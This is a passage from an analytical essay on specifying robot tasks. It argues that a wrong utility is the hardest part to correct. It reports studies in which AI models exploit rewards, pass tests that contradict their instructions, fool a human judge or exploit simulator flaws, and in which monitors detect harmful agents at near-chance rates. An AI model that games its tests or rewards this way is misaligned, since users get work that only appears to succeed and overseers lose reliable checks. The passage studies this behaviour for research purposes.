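The networks in Pan and colleagues' simulations learned what to aim for only from the reward. Language models have also learned a good deal about what people usually want, and the results of tests on them have been more mixed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to answer or refuse questions about images, using a reward that strongly favoured refusing. A stronger model judged that 42.6% of the smallest model's responses exploited the reward, compared with 18.3% of the largest model's.

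But size alone was not enough, since 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than before this training. When Yao and colleagues used a reward that also compared responses with reference answers, average quality improved at every size.

Programming tests show a similar pattern. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks with visible tests of single features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. All the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but none did as well as on the visible ones. The gap between the two scores was larger for larger programs, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

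*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found the opposite trend. Some of its tests contradicted the written instructions, so a program could pass them only by violating the instructions. More capable models generally passed these tests more often, although newer Claude models passed less often than an older one. On one set of tasks, a more strictly worded prompt reduced GPT-5's pass rate on such tests from 92% to 1%.

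Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at inferring what the tests and the specification are meant to achieve. If so, they are stronger partly because they have better information about the utility. The fifth premise therefore needs a qualification, because getting better at working out what people want can correct a wrong utility, even though getting better at sensing and acting does not. The robots that Luo and colleagues trained got better at opening the right drawer but also became more likely to open the wrong one, because the learned reward scored both highly.

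### Skill, computation and simple tasks

Few robots have yet been capable enough for a wrong utility to be their main problem. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) proposes laundry as the real test for humanoid robots, and most people can tell whether a shirt is folded. According to an *MIT Technology Review* report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), the most advanced robots can manage difficult tasks from their training but will probably fail at anything new. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) writes that nearly all visible progress in AI is in work that can be done inside a computer, and warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts.

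These are good reasons to think perception and physical skill have held robots back more than utilities have, but they don't show that sensors and actions are harder to specify. An engineer can state quite precisely that a robot cannot fold shirts, and teaching it to fold them changes its feasible set rather than correcting the description of that set.

Computation is another candidate for the hardest part. Hager and Durrant-Whyte mention the criticism that the best solutions in decision theory are often difficult or impossible to find. For example, nobody has found the best rule for Witsenhausen's cart, although all three parts are known. Simon's objection to prescriptions that nobody can compute applies here too. But even when people can't find the best rule, they can use the utility to compare two rules and keep improving on the ones they have. If the utility were wrong, the same search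 could make the outcome worse while appearing to succeed.

For some tasks the utility is easy to specify. Russell and Norvig describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt. The lighting never changes, only certain parts arrive, and the robot can only accept or reject them. A factory can usually put a price on both kinds of mistake. If letting a faulty part through costs 50 euros and throwing away a good one costs 2, the robot should reject any part with more than a 1 in 26 chance of being faulty. The third premise is false here, because the factory can get the numbers from its accounts. The camera is probably the hardest thing to model.

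A success test can also be easy to state but hard to carry out. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that vision-language models often detect success too early, and that false positives can lead a robot to seek states that only look like success. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human judge. The goal was clear, but the judge's information structure did not distinguish a grasp from a hand in front of the lens.

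### The person behind the door

The three parts are also hard to rank by difficulty because they depend on one another. Suppose that on one visit in fifty, somebody is standing just behind the door, and that driving into them has utility −10. If the model's only states are "door open" and "door shut", going through an open door has the same utility in the model whether or not anyone is there.

A designer who knows about the risk can lower that number to the average, 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.78. The robot then takes the detour on every visit. No utility over those two states can make the robot go through when the way is clear and take the detour when someone is there.

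Adding the person to the states allows the utility to treat the two cases differently. But if the robot cannot sense the person, it has to average over both cases and still always takes the detour. With a second sensor that always detects the person, it can go through when the door sensor reads "open" and nobody is there, which raises its expected utility from 0.8 to 0.876. The improvement requires states that include the person, the second sensor, a utility that counts the person and a detour to take.

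The choice of states depends on what people care about. A designer leaves out the colour of the carpet because it makes no difference to anyone, but may leave out a person by oversight. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar oversight as a "failure of abstraction". A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked because of a flaw in the simulator. They point out that designers seldom make such false assumptions explicitly, and that the details have usually never occurred to them. Whether the missing person counts as an error in the states, the sensors or the utility is largely a matter of convention, and any ranking of the parts by difficulty depends on that choice.

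### Hardest to measure, compute or correct

The utility is the hardest part to measure when a task involves things without a price or a clear test, such as patients' sleep, but not for the robot on the conveyor belt. The best decision rule is arguably harder to compute than the utility, but it is not one of the three parts of the description.

The argument best supports the claim that the utility is the hardest part to correct once it is wrong. Pan and colleagues tested several methods for detecting agents that had learned harmful behaviour, each of which compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each method had less than a 60% chance of ranking a harmful agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one on at least one of the five tasks, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

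A robot's own records may not reveal a mistake in its utility either. When the evening sun makes the door sensor misread, the log shows 18 spills per 100 visits instead of the expected 6. A robot that tries an infeasible action fails immediately. But the robot that wakes the ward spills 6 trays per 100 visits and earns 0.878 per visit by its written utility, exactly as its designer predicted. The designer will learn of the mistake only if somebody complains about the noise.
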